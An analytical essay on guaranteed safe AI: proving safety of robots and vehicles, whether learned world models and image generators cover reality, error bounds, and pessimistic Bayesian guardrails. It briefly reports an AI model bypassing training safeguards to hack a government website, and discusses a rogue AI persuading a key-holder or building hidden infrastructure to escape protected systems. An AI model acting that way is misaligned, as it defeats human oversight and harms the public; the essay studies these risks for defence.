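A self-driving car operates in the open world, so its engineers can't bound its domain as a firewall's engineers can. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for cars, robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. A verifier proves safety for every situation in a chosen region, and statistical methods limit the risk outside it, to keep the total risk below a threshold. The paper cites thresholds of one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one in a billion flight hours for aircraft.

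Outside Ω, it is enough to show that

*failure rate in simulation + sampling error + error in the simulated machine + error in the simulated surroundings < θ.*

Suppose a household robot may drop at most 10 items in 100,000. In 100,000 simulated tasks it drops two, both in situations outside Ω. With 95 per cent confidence, its drop rate in simulation is at most about 6.3 in 100,000, which leaves about 3.7 for the two modelling errors. If the simulation has no cats, and cats in real homes cause another 10 drops in 100,000, the robot exceeds its limit.

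The formula usefully includes the gap between model and world in the sum, where a regulator can ask about it. But someone has to supply a number for that gap, which He and colleagues say is hard because the real distribution of situations is irregular and has many dimensions. They suggest building the simulated surroundings with generative AI and learned world models. That would bring back a learned model whose coverage nobody has proved, as in the runway case, although its errors would matter only outside Ω.

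Strict thresholds also require very large samples. Showing by simple sampling that a failure rate is below one in a billion, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about three billion trials without a failure. He and his colleagues recommend methods that concentrate on the situations most likely to cause failures. These need fewer trials but do not remove the modelling errors.

### Dangers outside the boundary

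The most serious risks from advanced AI may lie outside any domain engineers can bound. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that if nobody can guarantee that drones never harm people or chatbots never misinform them, we should expect even less protection against losing control of an AI. A proof that an AI balances the power grid safely does not cover a different AI, or the same AI in another job.

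Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI would not eliminate all AI risk and that it does not try to shape an AI's goals. She argues that it could still protect critical infrastructure, which would limit the harm a rogue AI or a malicious person could do. She also expects many narrow applications to add up to fairly wide protection. However, separate proofs may not combine easily, because domains affect one another. Dalrymple's example is an epidemic lockdown, which changes the demand for electricity.

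Omohundro has said that he focuses on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals to an adversary's sensors, and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. He argues that if engineers could also protect the hardware that AI runs on, people could limit how much computing power an AI gets and whether it can copy itself.

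A large advantage of this approach is that the verifier has to model only the ways an attacker can reach the protected component, not the AI's goals or plans. For example, if a proof about a firewall covers every possible message, it covers any message a superintelligent AI could send.

Recent events show why this kind of protection matters. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. It also reports that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. AI can help defenders find and fix such flaws, but Ammann points out that it helps attackers find them just as well. By contrast, a proof that a component has no flaws of a given kind favours defenders.

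Omohundro's list does go beyond what engineers can bound. Nobody can write down everything a persuasive AI might say to the employee who holds the signing key. An AI might also avoid protected infrastructure by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem. He wants all AI systems to eventually run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before then to be the most dangerous. Until then, an attacker can look for anything unsecured, so the value of each verified component depends partly on how much of the surrounding old software engineers have replaced.

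## Can anyone check that a learned model leaves nothing out?

The builders of a learned model need evidence of its coverage, unlike a firewall's engineers, who can define every message an attacker might send. Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI agree that a proof does not cover what the model omits. Their first disagreement is about whether anyone can show that a model omits little enough.

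For the taxiing aircraft, the claim to check is

*for every real camera image x, the generator can produce an image within a distance ε of x.*

A single camera image that the generator cannot closely match refutes the claim that it leaves nothing out, but matching thousands of images does not prove the claim, which also covers images not yet taken.

### Finding the nearest image

For each of their 10,000 training images, Katz and colleagues calculated the closest image that the generator could produce. They measured closeness by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. A verification tool can solve this problem because it is the same kind of optimisation as finding the largest steering angle in a cell. An ordinary search might find a fairly close image but miss a closer one.

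The researchers then plotted all the distances. To summarize them in a single figure, one can pick a maximum distance and calculate the share of training images that have a match within it. Katz and colleagues call this share the recall. For scale, turning one white pixel black gives a distance of one.

The researchers used the measure to compare two small generators. One had learned to copy the pictures of their larger generator, and the other had trained directly against the network that spots fakes. The second was the rejected generator that seemed to draw only the runway between the centreline dashes, a common failure called mode collapse. The researchers could see this in sample pictures, and they confirmed it with the distances, which were larger than the copying generator's. In the worst match, a large part of a dash was missing. The copying generator's worst match only had the runway's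 edge line at a slightly wrong angle, in a state near the limit of the range, so the researchers chose that generator for the proof.

They also relied on recall when they narrowed each latent variable's range from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the ends were prone to artefacts. This removed 36 per cent of the possible latent settings but hardly changed recall on the training images.

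Those images are a weak test, though, because the generator was trained on them. They also all came from one 200-metre stretch of a single simulated runway, starting about 300 metres down it. High recall shows that the generator can reproduce its training images, but not that it can produce a skid mark further along the runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

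Pixel distance also doesn't reflect which differences matter to the controller. Changing all 128 pixels by about 9 per cent of the range from black to white gives a distance of one, the same as turning a single white pixel black. The faint speckle might have little effect on the controller's estimate of its position, while the black pixel might cause an error if it was part of a dash. Comparing the controller's responses to the two images would make more sense. Katz and colleagues did roughly this, and found that the controller's estimates of position and heading had similar errors on real and generated images. Simulated runs from nine starting positions also followed similar paths with either kind of image. These results are encouraging for ordinary runs, but nine runs would probably not include a rare view.

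### What larger generators left out

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for objects that GANs leave out when they generate images of churches and bedrooms. They used another network to label every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, then compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 photographs. People, cars and fences took up less of the generated church images than of the photographs. One bedroom generator left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture.

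The researchers then took photographs that contained the missing objects and searched for the closest image each generator could make. Large human figures disappeared in these images, and the rest of the scene looked as if nobody had been standing there. The researchers had expected the people to appear but be distorted.

For a safety proof this is a bad way to fail, because an empty street looks just as realistic as a busy one. If a road-scene generator had the same fault, a verifier could prove a car's brakes safe without ever considering a pedestrian, and nobody would notice by looking at the pictures. (Bau and colleagues were not writing about verification, so this application is an inference.)

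These generators are old, and newer ones did better even within the study. Bau and colleagues summarised the mismatch in objects as a single number, 428 for the worst of three generators of bedroom images and 23 for the best. The best one still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

The method can only find missing objects that are on its list of 336. It is also inexact, unlike the runway calculation, where Katz and colleagues could find the true minimum because their generator was tiny. Searching a 15-layer generator for the closest image tends to get stuck, so Bau and colleagues searched only the later layers. If the later layers can't make an image, the whole generator can't either. But even this easier search can miss an image that the later layers can make.

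### Why training does not reveal the gap

One might hope that a generator with large omissions would lose to the network that spots fakes. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that it need not. A fake-spotting network, or discriminator, with *p* parameters can make only a limited range of distinctions. Take a large enough random sample of real images, and every such discriminator will respond to the sample almost exactly as it responds to the full variety of real images. A generator that produced only the images in that sample would therefore pass. Leaving out constants, the sample needs about

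*p* log *p* / *ε*²

images, where *ε* is the advantage that the discriminator may keep. Giving the discriminator more training images doesn't help, because its size is the limit.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, checked whether this happens in practice with a test based on shared birthdays. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above half, even though a year has 365 days. Similarly, if a random sample of *s* items contains a duplicate about half the time, there are probably around *s*² different items to choose from. Arora and Zhang generated batches of faces, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and checked those pairs for duplicates by eye.

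For two of the GANs, batches of about 400 faces contained near-identical pairs at least half the time. That suggests about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the training data. For a third GAN, the batches had to be 1,000 faces, which suggests about a million distinct faces. A different generator, trained on small pictures in ten categories, produced duplicates within 50 pictures of cars, which suggests about 2,500 distinct cars. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs, so the generators had not simply memorised their data. Variety grew roughly in line with the discriminator's size, which is consistent with the theory.

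These results are a reason not to treat successful training as evidence of coverage, but they don't measure coverage. For example, a generator could produce a billion different images of kitchens and none of cats. A proof may also cover more than the birthday test finds, because a verifier considers every allowed setting of the latent variables, including settings that a random batch would almost never contain. The theorem applies only to training against a discriminator. Arora and Zhang point out that it does not carry over directly to variational autoencoders, and the faces those produced were too blurry for the birthday test.

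### Stating what coverage requires

In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter worked on image classifiers that should give the same answer when the lighting or weather changes. Nobody can write down every way that lighting can change a photograph, so they trained a generator on pairs of images, each an original and an altered version. They then defined two properties that the learned set of alterations should have.

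The "necessary subset" property holds for an original image and its altered version if the learned set contains an image within a chosen distance of the real altered one. "Sufficient likelihood" holds if the model gives the real altered image a high enough probability. The necessary subset property is enough for a proof that covers every case in the model, but a proof that bounds a probability also needs the model's probabilities to be right. The soup robot's model, for example, included wet floors but made them too rare.

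Wong and Kolter proved that a conditional variational autoencoder acquires both properties if training goes well enough. Roughly, for any pair on which the training objective reaches a given value, some latent setting within a known radius reproduces the altered image to within a known error. This is an advantage over a GAN, whose training score gives no such guarantee. But the theorem can't be applied to a pair that nobody has collected, because calculating the objective requires having the pair.

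Wong and Kolter therefore measured the error on images held out of training. It averaged 0.005 for 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage, and 0.006 for changes in lighting, using photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 different lights each. These errors are small, and because the test images were new, they are better evidence than recall on training images. But they are averages over kinds of alteration the researchers chose, so they don't show how large the worst error is.

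### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a builder fixes a generator and a tolerance, then collects 10,000 fresh images from a real runway camera. Each image is an independent draw from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and every one of them has a match within the tolerance. Let *p* be the chance that the next image has no match. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

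(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0003.

So up to 3 images in 10,000 could still have no match. The true rate might be zero, but 10,000 images aren't enough to show that. At one independent image a second, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means one unmatched image about every 56 minutes. The aircraft takes 40 seconds to cover 200 metres, so up to 1.2 per cent of such runs could include an unmatched image.

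The calculation fails if the builder adjusts the generator after seeing the images. Katz and colleagues' 10,000 pictures therefore can't be used, because the generator was trained on them and the researchers consulted them when narrowing the latent range. Independent images are also hard to get from a camera. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one sunny afternoon show many views of the runway in only one kind of weather.

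Changed conditions do more damage. Suppose the builder collected every image in daylight, and the aircraft later spends a share *q* of its time taxiing at dusk. In the worst case, no dusk image has a match, and the bound becomes

*chance of an unmatched image* ≤ 0.0003(1 − *q*) + *q*.

If *q* is 1 per cent, the bound rises to about 1.03 per cent, more than 30 times what it was. Nearly all of that comes from *q*, so another million daylight images would barely lower it. The builder can collect dusk images once somebody notices they are missing. But *q* also has to include snow, a dirty lens, new paint on the runway and conditions nobody has anticipated, and the builder can't estimate from the sample how common those will be.

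To get a random sample of the conditions a taxiing aircraft meets, an airport could pick runs by lottery from a year of ordinary traffic. Nobody can randomly sample the situations an AI system will face in the open world, because some have never happened and others will arise only from the system's own actions. Checking each case would also take longer than checking whether an image generator can closely match a real image, since a prediction about the effects of a drug or a policy may take years to fail.

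*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) similarly argues that physical systems keep changing, and that the events that matter most, such as rare faults and safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. The team wants world models that adapt on their own to each application in real time. That may well make the models more accurate, but each update changes the model, so a builder who wanted a bound of this kind would have to start counting again.

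### Video models as stand-ins for the world

The most direct recent evidence comes from robotics, where researchers use learned video models to test policies, the programs that choose a robot's next movement from its sensor readings. Testing a policy on a physical robot is slow and expensive, so the researchers give the policy's movements to a video model, which generates what the camera would see next. They then judge from the video whether the robot completed its task.

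In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested robot policies in a video model and used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, as the judge. The video model ranked the policies correctly. It reproduced the robot arm's movement well but had trouble with what happens when the arm touches things.

Researchers usually report the correlation between predicted and real success rates. It is 1 if the two lie exactly on a rising straight line, and near 0 if they are unrelated. *RoboScape* (2025) reports agreement with a conventional simulator. *PlayWorld* (2026), *RoboWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) report agreement with physical robots.

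| Test | What the researchers compared | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboScape* | One policy saved at different stages of training, on one lifting task, 100 runs each | Simulator | 0.953 |
| *PlayWorld* | Varied policies, with 20 real and 50 generated trials each | Physical robots | 0.877 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight general-purpose policies | RoboArena, a ranking based on physical trials | 0.989 |
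| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six general-purpose policies on the same 90 sessions | Physical robots | 0.983 |

These impressive results give some support to the expectation that learned world models will become good enough. Researchers can apparently find the best of eight policies in about 100 GPU-hours without running any of them on a robot.

A safety proof, however, requires a model that doesn't understate risk, and a high correlation between predicted and real results doesn't guarantee that. Suppose three policies fail in reality 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, and a video model predicts 1, 2 and 3 per cent. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every predicted risk is ten times too low. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match, and treats the results mainly as a way to rank policies. *GigaWorld-1*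 (2026) says scores should also preserve a policy's real risk profile, but a key measure it proposes is again a correlation between success rates.

The samples are also too small to reveal rare events. An accident that never happened in 90 real sessions with a policy could still happen in up to 3.3 per cent of sessions. *PlayWorld* did compare the kinds of failure in its real and generated trials, which is closer to a test of coverage, and found that they broadly agreed. But a kind of failure that occurs in one trial in 20 has a 36 per cent chance of never appearing in 20 trials.

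Predicting single attempts is harder than predicting averages, because mistakes in opposite directions no longer cancel. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best of several video models led to the right verdict 74 per cent of the time on whether an attempt succeeded, and the next best models were within three percentage points.

The mistakes do not always cancel out, either. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a test with four policies and three two-armed tasks, each at two levels of difficulty. The baseline model tended to show the robot completing the task after it had failed to grasp the object, so it left out failures that a verifier would need to find. A line fitted through that model's predictions assigns a success rate of almost 9 per cent to a policy that always fails. The researchers' own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and had almost no overall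 bias, though they checked it against a simulator, not physical robots.

All of these figures also depend on which policies the researchers tried. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues add that the value of a simulated evaluation depends partly on whether it covers the conditions in which the system will operate. A high correlation therefore rests partly on an assumption of coverage, so using it to prove coverage would be circular.

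### Testing video models on physics

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose video models follow physical laws. They gave eight models a starting picture and a description for each of 40 small experiments, had each model generate four videos per experiment, 1,280 in all, and then measured the videos. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at the height it left should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. That ratio doesn't depend on the speed of the throw or the scale of the picture, so a program can check it by counting pixels.

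The score out of 100 is 15 per cent visual consistency and 85 per cent physics. The physics part counts only if the video is consistent enough to measure. The best model, Seedance-2.5, scored 57.76 overall, and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, a world model meant for physical AI, scored 42.46. All eight models scored at least 93 on connected vessels, in which water settles at the same level. Every video of a ball in free fall passed the consistency check, but the average score was 26.61. Consistency accounted for at least 12 of those points, so physics contributed less than 15 of a possible 85. All eight models got zero for physics on a block of ice with a stone frozen inside it.

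Some of the failures were plain omissions, such as a mirror that produced no reflected ray. A ball that falls at the wrong rate is a surplus, because the model generates something that doesn't happen in reality. It is also an omission if the model never generates a ball falling at the right rate.

The measuring program is reliable on clean material. On 480 animations that Gao and colleagues had drawn to obey the laws, its average score was 97.5. It is less reliable on generated videos. When it ranked pairs of them, it agreed with a human judge 52 per cent of the time, while humans agreed with each other 57 per cent of the time, so a single low score may reflect a bad measurement.

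The scores also don't directly measure coverage. Four videos show what a model usually does, whereas a proof would cover everything the model could do, including a correct fall that it produces once in a thousand tries. But to cover those rare cases, a verifier would have to work through the whole model, and CogVideoX1.5-5B, one of the eight, has about five billion parameters, roughly 20,000 times as many as the runway generator. A model fitted to one robot in one kitchen might do much better than these general ones.

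Automated judges may be part of the problem. *Principia* (2026), a related set of physics tests, found that most vision-language models perform close to chance at telling physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones, and the best is right 67 per cent of the time. Several of the robotics results depend on judges of this kind. Deciding whether a cup ended up on a shelf is easier, but a judge that can't detect impossible physics may also count a success that the video model reached by impossible means.

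### A model that carries its own error estimate

A builder could also accept that the model is imperfect and measure how imperfect it is. Florent Delgrange's *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes research on abstraction error, the gap between the probabilities and rewards in a simplified model and those in the real environment. A verifier can allow for a measured gap, so a proof could use this kind of number directly, which it couldn't do with a physics score.

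Delgrange says current estimates of the gap are cautious, but often assume that the data will keep coming from the same distribution or that the agent has already explored every state. He gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it.

A hypothetical example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the model's error is 0.001 per step in the corridor and 1, the maximum, in the shortcut. When the robot takes only one step in a thousand in the shortcut, the average error is about 0.002, which looks excellent. When it takes half its steps there, the average rises to about 0.5, though only the robot's route has changed. If the robot had never entered the shortcut during training, the measured error would have been 0.001.

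Delgrange proposes certificates that the agent keeps updating and that mark unfamiliar routes as uncertified. This seems the right kind of answer, because it would confine the guarantee to places where somebody has measured the error. The proposal is so far a research agenda without experiments, and it requires the agent to recognise when a place is unfamiliar. The agent may fail to do so because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a model that has learned only what its task rewards can treat two situations as identical even if they differ in a way that matters for safety. If forklifts have never affected the robot's deliveries, its model may have no variable for them, and a corridor with forklifts will look like any other corridor.

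### What result would settle it

An experiment could settle the question for one runway, well enough for practical purposes. The builders would fix the generator and a tolerance, preferably one based on the controller's response, before anyone collected test data. An independent team would then record real taxi runs, picked at random over all seasons, and count those with any image that the generator could not match within the tolerance. If 30,000 independent runs produced none, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such runs would be one in 10,000. Recording that many would take 600 days at 50 runs a day. If the rate stayed within the bound in later years, the problem would be manageable for that runway, even without a proof of complete coverage.

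The same experiment would not settle the argument about world models for advanced AI, because critics mostly worry about conditions that change. A better test would let the critics choose the changes. Builders would publish a world model and a limit on how often real outcomes would fall outside its predictions. The critics would then pick new places, tasks and AI systems that had played no part in building the model, and someone would count how often the outcomes fell outside the predictions. Supporters would have the evidence they now lack if the count stayed within the limit, but if it exceeded the limit whenever conditions changed, it would be hard to keep claiming that such models can support a safety proof.

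The strength of the evidence would depend on the number of changes tested. If each change is treated as one draw and the limit held in all 200, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that it fails at the next change is still about 1.5 per cent. That bound assumes the next change resembles the ones the critics chose. This may be good enough for a delivery robot, but it would not be for a machine that could make a pathogen.

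## How much model error can a proof absorb?

Even a model that passes demanding tests will sometimes be wrong. If its builder knows roughly how often, they can apply a rule that Dalrymple and colleagues give as a very simple example, (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, where *ε* is the largest chance of an error at each of *n* steps.

If *ε* is one in 10,000, the rule guarantees the property with 99 per cent probability over 100 steps, but only about 37 per cent over 10,000 steps. For small errors, the result depends almost entirely on the product *εn*, which must be at most about 0.01 for a 99 per cent guarantee.

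| Task | Steps | Largest error per step for a 99 per cent guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-second taxi run, at 20 pictures a second | 800 | 1 in 80,000 |
| A longer task | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| A much longer task | 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| A household robot for a year, at 20 commands a second for 8 hours a day | 210 million | 1 in 21 billion |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 100 million, simple sampling would require about 300 million independent steps without an error. Treating a whole delivery as one step doesn't help, because *ε* must then cover everything that could go wrong during the delivery.

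The rule is often too pessimistic, since it treats every error in the model as if it caused an accident. It also ignores the way errors cluster. Suppose one home in 10,000 has a cat, and the robot's model is wrong at every step in those homes and never wrong elsewhere. The model is then wrong at one step in 10,000 on average, but a randomly chosen home has a 99.99 per cent chance of getting through all 10,000 steps without an error, compared with 37 per cent under the rule. Homes with a cat get no guarantee, because the model is always wrong there.

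The rule can also be too optimistic if someone misreads *ε*, which must limit the chance of error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If a builder knows only the overall error rate at each step, the safe formula is 1 − *εn*, which guarantees nothing over 10,000 steps with an error rate of one in 10,000.

### When the probabilities are slightly wrong

A model can also be wrong by a small amount at every step, for example by making wet floors a little too rare. The simulation lemma covers this case. It is a standard result in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions work best. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for environments with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them after each action.

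Suppose a model has *N* states, and every transition probability and average payoff in it is within *α* of the true value. Over *T* steps, the model then predicts the average payoff of any policy to within *d*, provided that *α* is no more than about

(*d* / (*N* × *T* × *G*))²,

where *G* is the largest possible payoff. This is extremely strict. For a grid of 10,000 states, 200 steps, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a prediction within 0.01, every probability would have to be right to within about 10⁻¹⁷, leaving out a constant.

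Much of that strictness comes from the method of proof. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks how much the model and reality overlap. Suppose that in every state, they agree on at least 1 − *ε* of the probability for what happens next. After *n* steps, they still agree on at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. In the same example, an error of about one in 10,000 per step, summed over all possible next states, is now small enough.

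This is the same expression as in Dalrymple and colleagues' rule, and it leads to a similar guarantee. If the verifier calculates a risk *r* of an accident within *n* steps, and one treats an accident as a state that the system never leaves, then

*real risk* ≤ *r* + 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr prove this with a pair of two-state environments that differ only in a small chance of moving from one state to the other. For the soup robot, suppose the bowl always stays upright in the model, but the real bowl has a one in 10,000 chance of tipping at each step. After 10,000 steps, the real bowl has a 37 per cent chance of still being upright, which is exactly the floor. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simpler version of the bound, which adds up the errors and limits the gap to *εn* or 1, whichever is smaller. Here the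 limit is 1, so it doesn't constrain the gap.

### Where the error limit has to hold

Kearns and Singh's lemma requires the model to be accurate for every action in every state. They also assume that the agent can see which state it is in, but a system that relies on a camera often can't. They leave very large state spaces to future work.

Their learning algorithm treats a state as "known" only after the agent has tried every action there many times. It merges all other states into a single state with no reward and no exit, so the model never predicts a reward from unknown states. A verifier could similarly count any step into an unknown state as an accident (this application is an inference). Getting enough known states is difficult. For the 10,000-state grid, the number of visits that Kearns and Singh prove sufficient is around 10³³ per state, again ignoring constants. Far fewer would probably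 be enough in practice, but trying every action in every state would still include harmful actions, such as pouring the soup on someone.

Later versions of the lemma relax the requirement. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the model's error over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the model, so a robot that never enters the cellar doesn't need an accurate model of it. Another version, in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), averages the error over data already collected, but adds a penalty for the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. This penalty would be large for a warehouse robot that trained in one corridor and then started using a shortcut.

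Learned models tend to do worse over long runs than these formulas suggest. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the cause is probably single-step error much larger than the theory allows, rather than the accumulation of errors, since error that grows in proportion to the number of steps is the best one can hope for in general. Image generators are an extreme case of large single-step error. Their pictures almost never match a camera's exactly, so *ε* is close to 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing, which is why Ma and colleagues assume only a close match.

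### Giving the verifier a range

A builder who doesn't trust a single probability can give the verifier a range. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) does this for systems that estimate their position from camera images. The method divides the possible states into cells and uses data to estimate how likely the system is to move from one cell to another. It then replaces each estimate with a confidence interval. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which every transition has a lowest and highest probability.

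Suppose a perception network misreads 20 out of 1,000 test images. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, and the verifier uses the value in that range that is worst for safety. If every interval used in the model contains the true value, the real system can be no more dangerous than the verifier's worst case. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a similar bound for learned controllers, showing that the true probability of failure within a given number of steps is at most the highest failure probability in the simplified model.

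These intervals allow for a small sample, but not for conditions that the sample lacks, such as snow.

Other methods make weaker assumptions. One represents a belief as a credal set, the philosopher Isaac Levi's term for a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Nondeterminism assumes even less because it needs no probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for modelling people, although they also allow each possible behaviour to be random itself.

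Sets could also help meet the requirement that the truth be among the theories considered. An ordinary theory has to give a probability for everything, but a set-valued theory might state only that a floor is wet on between 0 and 5 per cent of trips, regardless of the weather or who cleaned it. That can be true even if nobody could describe floors completely. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies learners with such hypotheses in bandit problems, which involve repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. Each hypothesis fixes only a set of distributions, an adversary chooses from within the set, and the learner has to find out which set is right.

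A related theory, infra-Bayesianism, extends Bayesian learning to hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in the worst case, the case that matters to a verifier. Ammann wants ARIA's modelling tools to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, the latter being the kind nobody can assign a probability to. The truth must still lie in the set, so the theory that stops at 5 per cent fails if a floor is wet on 10 per cent of trips.

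### What caution costs

Suppose a builder knows only that the chance of harm in each interaction with an AI system lies between 0 and 2 per cent. The worst case over 100 independent interactions is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A strict verifier would refuse to approve the system, because the probability of harm over 100 interactions could be as high as 87 per cent. But the system may be completely harmless, and the range could reflect a lack of data, since 149 interactions without harm are just enough to put the 95 per cent upper bound at 2 per cent per interaction. Lowering the worst case over 100 interactions to 1 per cent would require an upper bound of about 0.01 per cent per interaction, which would take about 30,000 harmless interactions.

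The builder could instead average over the range rather than take the worst value in it. If every rate between 0 and 2 per cent is equally likely, the chance of at least one harmful event in 100 interactions is about 57 per cent. This is lower than the worst-case figure, but the builder has no evidence that the rates are equally likely.

Dividing the problem into cases can reduce the error a proof must allow for in the easier ones. Suppose a perception network misreads 1 per cent of pictures in sunshine and 20 per cent in heavy rain. A single error range for all weather must allow for 20 per cent errors even in sunshine. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that earlier work with one model of perception for all conditions gave overly imprecise results, and builds a separate model for each condition instead. However, this requires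 someone to list the conditions and the system to identify which one it is in.

In some settings, a checker that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones, no matter how well it is engineered. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text, and a program that checks each output against a policy. The checker can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as a ban on programs that would ever delete a file, because no method can work out for every program what it will eventually do.

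The theorem doesn't establish how often a checker would block wanted outputs, since even infinitely many blocked outputs can be a tiny share of all wanted outputs. The paper also points out that blocking can create risk. For example, a robot that refuses to carry soup to someone in bed avoids spills but may leave that person hungry.

Experiments with present-day AI agents also suggest that more caution does not always bring more safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a world model to predict the results of an agent's actions. Giving the predictions a larger role improved safety with some models and in some environments, but not consistently. It could also reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, and it took much more computing. The predictions had no proof behind them, so the results are not evidence against verification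 itself. They suggest, however, that an inaccurate model can make a system less useful without making it much safer.

### Using the most pessimistic plausible theory

A verifier can use an estimate of harm that lies between the worst case and the average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of theories that all fit the data. One is right, but nobody knows which. Always using the theory that predicts the most harm would never underestimate the danger, but the least sensible theory could then determine the estimate. The paper therefore considers only theories that the data still make reasonably plausible.

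The method ranks the theories by their current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk of an action is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

Suppose the soup robot is about to cross a marble floor, and the verifier has three theories.

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of a spill |
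|---|---|---|
| Only wet floors are slippery | 90% | 0.1% |
| Polished floors are slightly slippery | 9.9% | 1% |
| Marble is very slippery | 0.1% | 40% |

With *α* at 0.05, the method drops the last theory and estimates the risk at 1 per cent. Lowering *α* to 0.0001 makes it keep all three theories and raises the estimate to 40 per cent.

The theorem tells a builder which *α* is safe. Let *P* be the true theory's weight before any data arrived, and let *δ* be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If *α* is less than *δP*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at every step and for every possible action,

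*true probability of harm* ≤ *highest probability of harm among the remaining theories*.

The proof works because data from the true theory may lower its weight for a while, but seldom by much. The chance that the weight ever falls below *δ* times its starting value, *P*, is at most *δ*. Unless that happens, the weight is always at least *δP*, which is more than *α*, so the method never drops the true theory. The data need not be independent, and the conditions may change over time, as long as the true theory describes the changes.

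If the true theory starts with a weight of one in 1,000 and the builder accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, *α* must be less than 0.00005. The robot's verifier must then account for the 0.1 per cent theory about marble, and will probably keep the robot off the floor.

The theorem also limits only the probability of harm at each step. If the guardrail allows any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent, the probability of harm over 25 such actions can reach 93 per cent.

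### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated bandit game, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between ten options. Each option has ten features that are present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by giving them all equal weight. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the game ends, so the agent has to seek high rewards while avoiding the very highest. A game lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

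When *α* was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When *α* was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a simpler guardrail that averages over all the theories. At high values of *α*, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

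With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once *α* is above about 0.001. At larger values, the inequality held much more often than the theorem requires, but it failed mostly on dangerous actions, where failures matter most. The researchers list excessive caution as an open problem.

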